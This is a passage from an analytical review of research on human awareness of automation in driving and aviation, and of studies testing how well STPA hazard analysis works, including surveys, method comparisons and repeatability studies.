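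Researchers now often measure operators' awareness by freezing the simulation without warning, hiding the display and asking questions. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard version of this technique, with three levels of questions, about what the display showed (perception), what it meant (comprehension) and what will happen next (projection). In a driving simulation, researchers could ask who is steering, which tasks the program has taken over in the last minute, and what will happen if the driver lets go of the wheel.

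The overall percentage of correct answers can be misleading. Suppose a program steers for 90 percent of a drive, and researchers freeze the simulation at random moments to ask who is supposed to be steering. A driver who always answers "the program" will be right about 90 percent of the time but wrong whenever the driver is supposed to be steering. If the researchers score the two states separately and average the scores, this driver gets 50 percent, the same as expected from random guessing. The researchers also need to freeze the simulation often enough in the rarer state, particularly just after a handoff.

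Other measures have different weaknesses. Participants can rate their own awareness, but those who are confidently wrong will rate it highly. Eye trackers, like BlueCruise's driver monitor, record where people look but don't establish what they understood. Researchers can also measure whether people act correctly, but they may then mistake a lucky guess for knowledge or a slow response for ignorance.

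### Drivers who get no warning

A driver's duties in a partly automated car depend on the level of automation. According to *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*, a driver at Level 2 of the industry's scale must continuously supervise the car and the road, while research on Level 3 focuses more on whether drivers are ready to take over when the car alerts them. If the car doesn't detect a problem, it gives no alert, and the driver has to notice the problem unaided, as in the BlueCruise crashes.

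*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) examines silent automation failures. Forty-eight people drove in a simulator with interfaces intended to help them anticipate what would happen, while researchers recorded their brain and muscle activity, questionnaire answers and driving. The drivers' awareness of the situation was a main link between the interface they used and how well they took over from the automation. This gives designers some reason to build displays that help drivers understand the situation, including the automation and the traffic. But the link is an association, so it may be that more attentive drivers score higher on awareness and also take over better, whatever the display.

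In the same experiment, drivers were more aware at night but trusted the automation less. A display tested only in daylight could therefore seem more or less useful than it would be after dark. The researchers also warn that richer information can increase trust but may overload drivers.

The simulator in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) combined a tablet display with dashboard lights, sounds and voice messages. While the automation was active, the tablet could show the speed limit, the type of road, roadworks ahead and a "medium" level of perception. The perception level is closer to what the BlueCruise drivers lacked than a mode icon would be, because it gives some indication of how well the car can sense its surroundings. But drivers can't tell from it whether the car will brake for a stationary vehicle. Researchers can measure the combined effect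 of cues presented together, but they need separate conditions to find out whether the light or the voice made the difference.

*ELI* compares a conversational assistant based on a language model with ordinary takeover requests. On an urban route lasting about eight minutes, drivers met three situations that could require their help. With the assistant, they could work with the automation to handle a situation, while with takeover requests they took control themselves. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two conditions differ in who drives afterwards as well as in how the car communicates, and either could explain a difference in performance. Researchers could isolate the effect of conversation by having the assistant and the takeover requests lead to the same handoff.

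Drivers' expectations also depend on what the automation has done before. *How Can I Trust You?* studied forty people with little or no experience of automated driving, who each completed three drives of about fifteen minutes without being told the system's limits. In the last drive, the automation failed near the beginning for some participants and near the end for the others, so researchers could compare people who had seen it work for different lengths of time. The San Antonio driver, by contrast, had far more experience with his car.

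Researchers can similarly test the effect of a feature's name by giving two groups the same car and instructions but telling each group a different name for the automation. They should ask both groups what the car will do, as well as whether the feature is on. The San Antonio driver seems to have known which mode his car was in, so he would have scored as fully aware on a test that covered only the mode.

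### A crew member and an automated pilot

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested what happens when automation takes over avoiding danger (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*). Participants sat in a simulated aircraft and identified ships while an automated pilot flew. Some ships were hostile and could damage the aircraft if it entered the zone around them. In one condition, the automated pilot followed a search pattern and the participant had to redirect it around these zones. In the other, it changed course by itself to avoid them, though the participant could still choose where to go.

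*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. It analyses data from 27 participants, 22 of whom had no flight experience. Each participant completed eight scenarios, which combined four kinds of automation with an easy version of the task (ten ships moving at 5 knots) and a hard one (twenty ships at 15 knots).

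The avoidance program used control barrier functions, which limit how fast an aircraft may approach a forbidden area. If the aircraft is at distance *r* from a ship whose zone has radius *D*, the program calculates *h* = *r*² − *D*², which is positive outside the zone and zero at its edge. It then allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α(0) = 0. The closer the aircraft gets, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not approach at all. For example, with a zone of 3 km and an invented rule α(*h*) = 2*h* per minute, the aircraft could close at up to 3.2 km per minute from 5 km away, 1.75 km per minute from 4 km away, and zero at 3 km. Among the commands that satisfy the rule for every ship, the program picks the one nearest to what the automated pilot would otherwise have done.

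With few ships, participants suffered almost no damage in either condition. With many, the program reduced damage, but missions took longer. Scores combining damage and time also varied less with the program. In the hard version, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.163 when participants had to steer around the zones themselves.

Sometimes, however, no command satisfied the rule for every approaching ship. The automated pilot then gave no warning and kept flying towards the danger, and participants who did not redirect it took damage. The researchers attribute at least five unusually bad damage scores to these failures. The narrower range covers only the middle half of the scores and leaves out the worst ones, so it does not support their argument that it ensures a minimum quality even with the least skilled operator.

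Unlike the program in the carrier example, this one produced evidence of a problem, because its search for a safe command failed. Designers could have used that result to trigger an alert, which a control structure would show as an arrow from the avoidance program to the crew member. Agbeyibor and colleagues interpret the participants' failure to step in as over-reliance, but the lack of an alert and the number of ships may also explain it.

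The study's result on awareness is weaker than it looks. In the hard version, 70.3 percent of participants answered a question about the situation correctly when they had to avoid the zones themselves, but only 44.4 percent did when the program avoided them. The difference was seven people out of 27, which the fuller account reports as statistically significant. But each scenario ended with a single question, and the shorter paper's example questions differ between the two conditions. One was how many red targets appeared, and the other was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second may have been harder. Neither question was about who was in control or what the automated pilot would do next.

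The eye-tracking results also show that gaze is a poor measure of awareness. When there were more ships, participants looked at the control station more but answered fewer questions correctly. Time spent looking at the station did not differ significantly between the two kinds of automation.

The group's later experiments use a wider range of tasks. In *Human-AI Interaction in Autonomous Medical Evacuation Helicopters*, Doda, Feigh and colleagues (2025) found that novice medics could complete evacuation missions with an automated pilot despite emergencies such as an engine failure or a wrongly calibrated sensor. According to the thesis abstract in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor*, another experiment adjusted the avoidance program's safety margins to the operator's attention, which improved safety and kept missions efficient. Such a program needs a process model of the operator.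 If it infers attention mainly from gaze, it could make the same mistake as BlueCruise's monitor.

### Consent and explanation

Giving people more information about the automation and asking for their consent are separate design choices. Vogl and colleagues tested both with 24 US Army aviators, who each completed four ten-minute sessions. The aviators responded to lights, followed radio instructions, kept a moving circle on target and managed fuel. A program could take over any of these tasks when it estimated that their workload was too high.

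In half the sessions, the program suggested taking over a task or returning it, and the pilot decided. In the other half, it switched control by itself and the pilot could not reverse the decision. The researchers also varied whether an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change. Switches for the automation stayed on the screen either way, so the panel mainly showed why control might change. The table gives average scores, where 1 is the best possible.

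| Extra panel | Who decided on a handoff | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Aviator | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| No | Program | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Yes | Aviator | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Yes | Program | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The comprehension questions covered which tasks the program had taken over since the previous freeze, so they come closer than the Georgia Tech questions to measuring awareness of who has control. Pilots did better on them when they decided on the handoffs themselves, with or without the panel, probably because people remember a handoff better if they have agreed to it. Asking for consent therefore also confirms the handoff, which was the step missing when steering moved between consoles on the McCain.

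The effect of the panel is much less clear. Vogl and colleagues conclude that people anticipated events better without it, but their averages show the opposite, 0.29 without the panel and 0.63 with it. Mislabelled columns would not explain this, because swapping the labels would make the comprehension scores contradict the conclusion instead. Vogl and colleagues also report that the panel increased workload, yet the aviators' own workload ratings averaged about 61 out of 100 both with and without it. The recommendation to ask for consent has better support than the one to hide the panel by default.

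The Georgia Tech experiment offers some further support for consent. In the hard version, awareness was highest when the automated pilot proposed a new search pattern and waited for the participant to accept or reject it, although the problem with the questions applies here too. In another condition, participants had to request course changes, and the automation could refuse. It displayed an alert when it refused but did not explain why. This condition caused the most frustration, and participants complained that they could not see the automation's reasoning.

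The later Georgia Tech thesis reports that more information improved performance and teamwork in an experiment with several automated agents. It says people need to understand an automated partner's actions, plans, reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainties. The panel in the Army study covered only the aviator's workload and the thresholds for a handoff, which may be why that study recommends showing information selectively while the thesis recommends more of it. An operator deciding whether to intervene probably gains more from knowing what the automation will do next than from a graph of their own workload.

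### From a simulator to everyday use

Accident risk depends on more than the error rate measured in a simulator. The chance of harm on one flight is roughly *r* × *m* × *u*, where *r* is the chance that the misleading situation arises, *m* is the share of operators who misjudge it, and *u* is the chance that their mistake goes uncorrected and causes harm. Sarter and Woods estimated *m* for an early abort at 80 percent. Using invented values for the other two, if the situation arose once in 10,000 flights and one mistake in 100 led to harm, there would be one harmful event in 1.25 million flights. A display that halved the share of mistaken pilots would halve that risk, but engineers would need records from actual flights to estimate *r* and *u*.

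The value of *m* measured in a simulator may also be wrong. Participants know that researchers are watching and may expect something to go wrong, which could make them more alert than on an ordinary trip. But damage to a simulated aircraft has no consequences for them, so they may take risks they would avoid in a real one. The Georgia Tech study lasted about two and a half hours, which is too short to show whether people come to rely on automation after months of reliable service or gradually learn its limits.

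The choice of participants also limits how well these results apply to working crews. The airline pilots in the 1993 study flew with an instructor who was helping to run the test, so the study could not measure how often a second pilot would have caught a mistake. The Army aviators were experienced, but each worked alone on an artificial set of tasks. The Georgia Tech participants were mostly beginners, which suits a study of aircraft that carry no trained pilot but makes the results hard to apply to professional crews.

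A control-structure analysis can help researchers choose which situations to test. For the XQ-58A, they could put remote pilots in a simulator, turn on autonomy mode while the neural network was not flying, and ask the pilots who or what was in control. One group would see the original indication and the other the clearer one that Bowers and Thomas recommended. The experiment would measure how often each group answered wrongly.

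## How well the analysis works: expert surveys, comparisons and repeatability studies

A simulator trial could show that the XQ-58A's original indication misleads pilots, but it could not show whether engineers needed STPA to notice the problem. To find out how much the method contributes, researchers have surveyed experts who tried it, compared its results with those of older techniques, and checked whether people who repeat an analysis get the same answer. The surveys are the most favourable to STPA and the repeatability studies the least.

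### What the aviation specialists concluded

Thomas and Van Houdt's evaluation for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), dated July 2024 and reissued in May 2025, is largely a survey of people who had just learned STPA. About twenty specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA took part. More than 80 percent had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so they knew the existing methods well.

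Early participants chose the survey questions before anyone reviewed the method. The specialists then learned STPA in meetings and workshops and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard assessments. They did not learn which safety problems had been discovered in service until afterwards. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the specialists found real flaws in design, requirements and human interactions that professional teams using standard methods had missed.

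Everyone who answered said STPA was a stronger way to identify and document critical assumptions about human factors and automation. More than two-thirds gave a favourable answer to every question. Most thought STPA would catch the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice does.

Participants could skip questions, so these are shares of those who answered. If only 11 of 20 people answered, 8 favourable answers would make a two-thirds majority. The 737 MAX question has further weaknesses, because the discussions of the accidents ran long, some people who answered had missed part of them, and everyone already knew what had gone wrong. Thomas and Van Houdt mention regulators and industry groups that used STPA to identify the aircraft's vulnerabilities before they received the investigators' findings. That is better evidence than a survey,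 although these analysts already knew the aircraft had crashed.

The authors had a stake in the result, since Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors at the FAA. The specialists could still have judged the method independently, but they did not learn another new method to compare it with. Several called the existing approaches heavy and burdensome, so some of their enthusiasm may have been for any alternative.

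About 70 FAA staff in three earlier training classes had also said that the agency would benefit from STPA. A few comments were more doubtful. One person was "not sure how an oversight org would use directly" a method meant for designers, and another wrote that "the management is a big issue". The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, involved more than 60 of its staff in a similar programme of seminars, workshops and group exercises, and concluded that STPA could streamline part of its review guidance. These judgements are useful for assessing whether regulators could work with the method, but they do not measure how many hazards it finds or misses.

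The FAA evaluation did not cover a full certification project either. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend that as the next step, with a team from the FAA and industry applying STPA to a real application.

### Flaws that the standard assessment had missed

The specialists' practical projects are better evidence than their opinions, because the organisers could check the results against events. But the choice of systems favoured STPA, since each system had problems that the standard assessment had already missed. A fairer test would also include systems whose flaws the standard assessment had caught, to see whether STPA misses any, and would count STPA's false alarms.

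Thomas ran a stricter comparison in 2020, which the FAA report summarises. Separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault trees, and failure modes and effects analysis to a cooling system with automation and human operators. To protect against hindsight, none of them were told about the incidents that had occurred once the real system was in operation. Only the analysts using STPA found the flaws behind those incidents, including undocumented assumptions about the operators. Because the teams were separate, STPA did not simply benefit from a second look at the system. However, the comparison covered only one system, and whoever chose it presumably knew what had gone wrong.

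The most persuasive case in the report concerns a Rolls-Royce engine control system that had passed the standard process and flown for two years. Analysts then used STPA to find 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes. Other aircraft received control systems with the same intended functions, which the FAA approved without STPA. On two occasions, one of these systems unexpectedly shut down both engines in operation. Thomas and Van Houdt write that the causes were those predicted with STPA years earlier, including pilot actions that the safety assessment had not anticipated and inconsistent functions that confused pilots.

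Here the analysis came before the events, so nobody could have fitted it to them. However, the analysts had studied a different aircraft's system, so someone had to judge whether the causes were the same. The FAA report cites Thomas for that comparison. It would also help to know how many of the 30 causes have ever occurred anywhere, because a long list is more likely than a short one to include the cause of the next accident, even if most of its entries are wrong.

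Johnson's comparison for uncrewed aircraft, mentioned earlier, shows how the choice of reference list can affect a score. A separate team had carried out a functional hazard assessment, the standard aircraft method of listing functions and asking what happens if each one fails. According to the FAA report, the assessment did not cover five of Johnson's nine coordination categories, which contained about 45 percent of the known scenarios. In the other four, it missed 55 percent of the scenarios that STPA had identified. If both figures refer to the same list, the assessment missed about three-quarters of it (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.75). But if the list came from STPA, then STPA scores 100 percent by definition, and the comparison leaves out any hazards that the other team found and Johnson missed.

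Thomas and Van Houdt also tabulate 60 published uses of STPA in aviation. Most come from presentations at the method's own annual workshop, and none describes an older technique finding something that STPA missed. The table may leave out failures, because people disappointed by a method are unlikely to present at its workshop. It may also leave out some successes. The specialists said that a manufacturer has little reason to tell a regulator about a weakness that only a new method has exposed, since doing so could lengthen certification.

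*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, reports more mixed results in its literature review. In several of the comparisons it cites, STPA found everything that the older methods found and more. In another, on a system that helps cars avoid forward collisions, STPA found more software errors, but failure modes and effects analysis found more component failures. One would expect this, since STPA starts from commands and failure modes and effects analysis starts from parts. A team looking for false beliefs about who is in control has good reason to use STPA alongside its failure analysis.

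### A model airliner and an indicator of health

The test team at NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, applied STPA to its Scaled Flight Demonstrator, a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. Engineers had already analysed the aircraft's component failures, so the team left those out and used STPA to examine commands from the ground crew and the control station. *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test* reports that the team examined 33 commands and found 73 ways they could be unsafe.

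Several assumptions turned out to be wrong while the team was still drawing the control structure. For example, the testers had treated a "Datalink Management Unit" as a controller until the design engineers explained that it was a network switch. In another session, everyone insisted that the flaps did not move when the pilot commanded a roll. After the team consulted the documentation, the engineer who had programmed the controller acknowledged that the code did contain a command to move them, but that it was disabled. The team was apparently right about how the aircraft behaved, but none of them had known that the code contained a command that could be re-enabled.

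The analysis also found an indicator that could mislead the operator about who was in control. The indicator belonged to a guidance program that could fly test manoeuvres. It showed that the program was healthy and should be able to take control, but not whether it had done so. An operator who ordered the handoff and saw that the program was healthy might stop flying the aircraft before anything else had taken control of it.

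The design was largely fixed, so the team wrote a procedure instead. Operators were to switch modes from manual and expect that the program would not take over. That expectation is safer if it proves wrong, because someone who expects to keep flying will stay at the controls. But the procedure works only if operators distrust a reassuring indicator every time they follow the procedure.

This finding closely resembles the one on the XQ-58A, but it is not fully independent confirmation. The NLR paper cites Bowers and Thomas's analysis of that aircraft, so the testers may have known to look for the same flaw. If so, the case supports checking the next design for known problems, which takes less work than a full analysis.

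The NLR study is less informative as a comparison of methods. Flight testers normally use a test hazard analysis, a worksheet on which they record each hazard and its effects. The team's opinion that STPA is likely to identify more risks is not based on a count of what each method found.

*Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), an MIT thesis supervised in part by Leveson, makes a more direct comparison. Montes, a US Air Force major, applied STPA to a flight test project, compared the results with those of traditional test-safety planning, and surveyed test professionals about the method's usefulness. These professionals would have to work with such a plan, so they were well placed to judge whether it would help them, but a survey cannot establish which plan would prevent more accidents. Montes also proposed an extension of STPA for human controllers, as France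 did a year later.

### Whether a second analysis gives the same answer

If a method's results depend mostly on who uses it, a successful case study is better evidence of the analyst's skill than of the method's quality. Researchers test this by checking whether the same person gets the same results on two occasions (intra-rater reliability), whether different people agree (inter-rater reliability), and whether the results match those of experts (a form of validity).

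Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, tested the first and third of these for STPA and two other methods. Analysts use EAST Broken Links to examine failures in the connections between tasks, people and information, and Net-HARMS to look for new risks that arise when existing ones interact. Analysts found the most risks with STPA. But all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The methods may be about equally good, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

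The researchers scored the results with signal detection theory, which counts false alarms as well as hits. A common way to combine the counts is the Matthews correlation coefficient. If *H* is the number of hits, *M* misses, *F* false alarms and *C* correct rejections, the coefficient is

(*HC* − *FM*) / √[(*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*)].

It equals 1 for perfect agreement with the experts and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose experts consider 40 of 100 possible risks real, and two analysts produce the following invented results.

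| Analyst | Risks listed | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 24 | 6 | 16 | 0.53 |
| Thorough | 60 | 34 | 26 | 6 | 0.42 |

The thorough analyst finds ten more real risks but gets the lower score. An engineer might still prefer that list, because a missed hazard can lead to the loss of an aircraft, while checking a false alarm only takes some time. So neither the high number of risks found with STPA nor its modest score shows how useful it is. The coefficient also uses the experts' list as the correct answer, so a real risk that the experts overlooked counts as a false alarm.

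The closest evidence on agreement between different people concerns CAST, an accident-investigation method based on the same theory as STPA. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners used CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet to analyse a fatal 2018 collision in Arizona between an automated Uber test car and a pedestrian, then repeated the work four weeks later. Agreement between people, based on a subsample of ten participants, was significantly higher with CAST than with the other two methods, but the correlations for all three were weak to moderate.

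The practitioners worked alone, under exam conditions, with an hour for each method. Those conditions were harder than normal practice, so experienced teams might agree more. But the task was also easier in one respect, because the researchers gave everyone a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms, and a list of 17 contributory factors to classify. The practitioners didn't have to decide which controllers to draw or notice that an arrow was missing, which is where the NLR team found many of its false assumptions. Two teams that each drew a control structure from scratch could easily differ more.

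The same article cites a 2019 study by Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. The causal factors identified by different analysts overlapped by 65 percent when they used CAST and by 38 percent when they used AcciMap. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues separately tested how closely trained practitioners matched experts. They concluded that users need more proof that such methods work before they can rely on them with confidence.

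Thomas and Van Houdt, by contrast, say that people with standard STPA training consistently found the flaws in the Rolls-Royce engine control system. Both results can be true, because analysts may all find the same serious flaw and still produce very different lists overall. Agreement on a single flaw helps a manager judge whether STPA would have caught a particular accident. Judging whether a finished analysis is complete requires agreement across the whole list, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

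### Five analysts or one team

Shared models involve groups, so tests of people working alone may understate how well the models perform. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals did poorly with Net-HARMS, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the individual analyses. Experts who reviewed the false alarms also thought some might be credible risks.

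*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* argues against relying on pooling, because combining unreliable analyses adds false alarms along with hits. A simple calculation shows how much the result depends on the rule for combining lists. Suppose five analysts work independently, and each has a 40 percent chance of noticing a given real hazard and a 10 percent chance of raising a given false alarm.

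| What goes on the final list | Chance of including the real hazard | Chance of including the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst's findings | 40% | 10% |
| Anything that at least one of the five noticed | 92% | 41% |
| Anything that at least two of the five noticed | 66% | 8% |

The last rule works poorly for hidden assumptions. In the carrier example, it would discard a warning about the wind estimate that came only from someone who had landed on a ship. A team working from one diagram can keep everything anyone noticed, then remove false alarms without a vote by checking each item with the person who would know.

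Members of real teams do not work independently. A confident engineer may talk others out of a correct objection, or everyone may share the same mistake. None of these studies compares people who discuss one control structure with the same number of people who work separately and have their analyses pooled afterwards. That comparison would show what the shared model adds.

### The cost of an analysis and the need for a facilitator

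The NLR authors needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable applying STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt set a much higher standard for leading a project. They say a team should include a qualified facilitator, who typically needs years of experience on large, successful STPA projects. Reading papers, they say, gives only a minimum familiarity. Engineers who are proficient in other methods often find the change of mindset the biggest hurdle. The FAA has too few staff with practical experience, and it lacks detailed criteria for reviewing an analysis that a manufacturer submits.

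This requirement also makes the method harder to test. A project may succeed because of the facilitator rather than the method, and a supporter can blame a failure on an unqualified facilitator. Researchers could avoid this problem by defining who counts as a qualified facilitator before the trial and giving equally experienced leaders to the teams using other methods.

L3Harris, a defence contractor, reported that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than standard techniques, while the NLR team found it much slower than a test hazard analysis. These findings may be compatible, because a method can take less time per hazard and still take longer overall if it identifies many more hazards.

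Elizebeth and colleagues analysed flights between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome. They identified 317 unsafe commands and took only the 110 with the highest priority to the final step. Those alone produced 377 causal factors and 432 requirements, which the researchers cut to 124 distinct, high-priority ones. Of these, 56 were gaps in existing aviation regulations, policies or procedures. The result is useful to a regulator, but the study does not explain how the other 207 unsafe commands, about 65 percent of the total, could occur.

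The researchers ranked the commands by the severity of the loss, the controller's position in the hierarchy and experts' scores for how likely each event was and how easily someone could detect it. Some ranking is unavoidable when time is short, but judgements of likelihood can bring back the kind of belief that STPA is supposed to question. The NLR team deliberately left probabilities out so that nobody could dismiss a case by saying "the operator would never do that". A developer who wrote a label may think people are very unlikely to misread it and so give a low score to the confusion that the analysis should examine. Operators should therefore score such cases separately from developers, and a large difference between their scores would be a reason to analyse the case, whatever its average score.

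### When coordination changes during operation

Avi Harel of the consultancy Ergolight also criticizes the method's scale and cost, as part of a broader objection. In *STPD*, Harel (2026) argues that STPA depends on engineers identifying hazardous scenarios during design, which becomes unrealistic when components adapt and the people and programs in a system keep changing how they coordinate. The number of possible states grows exponentially, and trying to list every unsafe command becomes expensive and cumbersome.

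One of Harel's examples is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2001. When someone replaced the battery of a GPS unit that held a target's coordinates, the unit restarted in navigation mode and replaced those coordinates with its own position. Nothing had broken, but the unit was in navigation mode while its users were carrying out a task that required a different mode.

Harel proposes making the current task, or scenario, an explicit variable that every component can read. The system would allow only commands that fit the scenario. When the scenario changed, the components would go into a safe mode until all of them confirmed the change. In the Kandahar case, a program could have detected that navigation mode did not fit a targeting task and withheld the coordinates.

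STPA-Teaming addresses part of this objection, because its nine interactions make analysts consider structures that change, and its coarse descriptions leave fewer combinations to review. But it cannot cover a change that nobody thought of during design. Leveson's assumption-based indicators help a little more, because engineers keep checking recorded assumptions once the system is in service. However, a handoff can go wrong in a second, and engineers might do these checks after each flight or each month.

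Harel's own remedy has a similar limit, since designers must define the scenarios in advance. If none of them fits, the system is supposed to fall back to a safe mode, but an aircraft short of fuel over the sea may not have one. Making the components agree can also hide an error. If the operator's display and the landing program both read "landing confirmed" from the same mistaken record, the operator will not see a disagreement that might have warned of the mistake. Harel accepts that the approach depends on well-defined scenarios, that keeping components synchronised could cause delays, and that it still needs empirical validation.

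A narrower version would be easier to justify. Engineers could use the team extensions during design to identify the few beliefs about control that matter most, then have software check those beliefs continuously. On the XQ-58A, for instance, the flight computer could compare the autonomy-mode setting with the source of the commands it was accepting and warn the pilot whenever autonomy mode was on but the agent was not flying.

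### Help from language models

Harel also suggests using large language models, programs trained to generate text, to reduce the work of an analysis. They could identify possible unsafe commands, generate alternative scenarios and look for hidden assumptions. Harel warns that they can also produce convincing but false explanations, and wants formal models and validated engineering constraints to take precedence over their output. Harel bases these arguments on how the programs work rather than on a trial.

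A trial could score a program the way Hulme and colleagues scored human analysts, counting false alarms as well as hits. Counting only the hazards it lists would reward the program for producing long lists, and Elizebeth and colleagues already had more unsafe commands than they could follow up. A program would save such a team more time by sorting and checking entries than by generating new ones. The trial should therefore also record how many hours people spend reviewing the program's output.

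Language models are likely to be better at finding inconsistencies between documents than at finding undocumented assumptions. A model that has the requirements, the code and the operating manual can detect, say, that they give different conditions for the same mode change. It could also generate a question about whether pilots might misread a lever, but a pilot would have to answer it.

The NLR team valued the shared understanding its members gained from building the control-structure diagram, and reported that people who missed the sessions could not easily acquire it later. If a program drafts the diagram instead, engineers may approve the tidy result without discovering that they disagree. A team could avoid this by drawing its own version first, then comparing it with the program's draft to find arrows missing from either.
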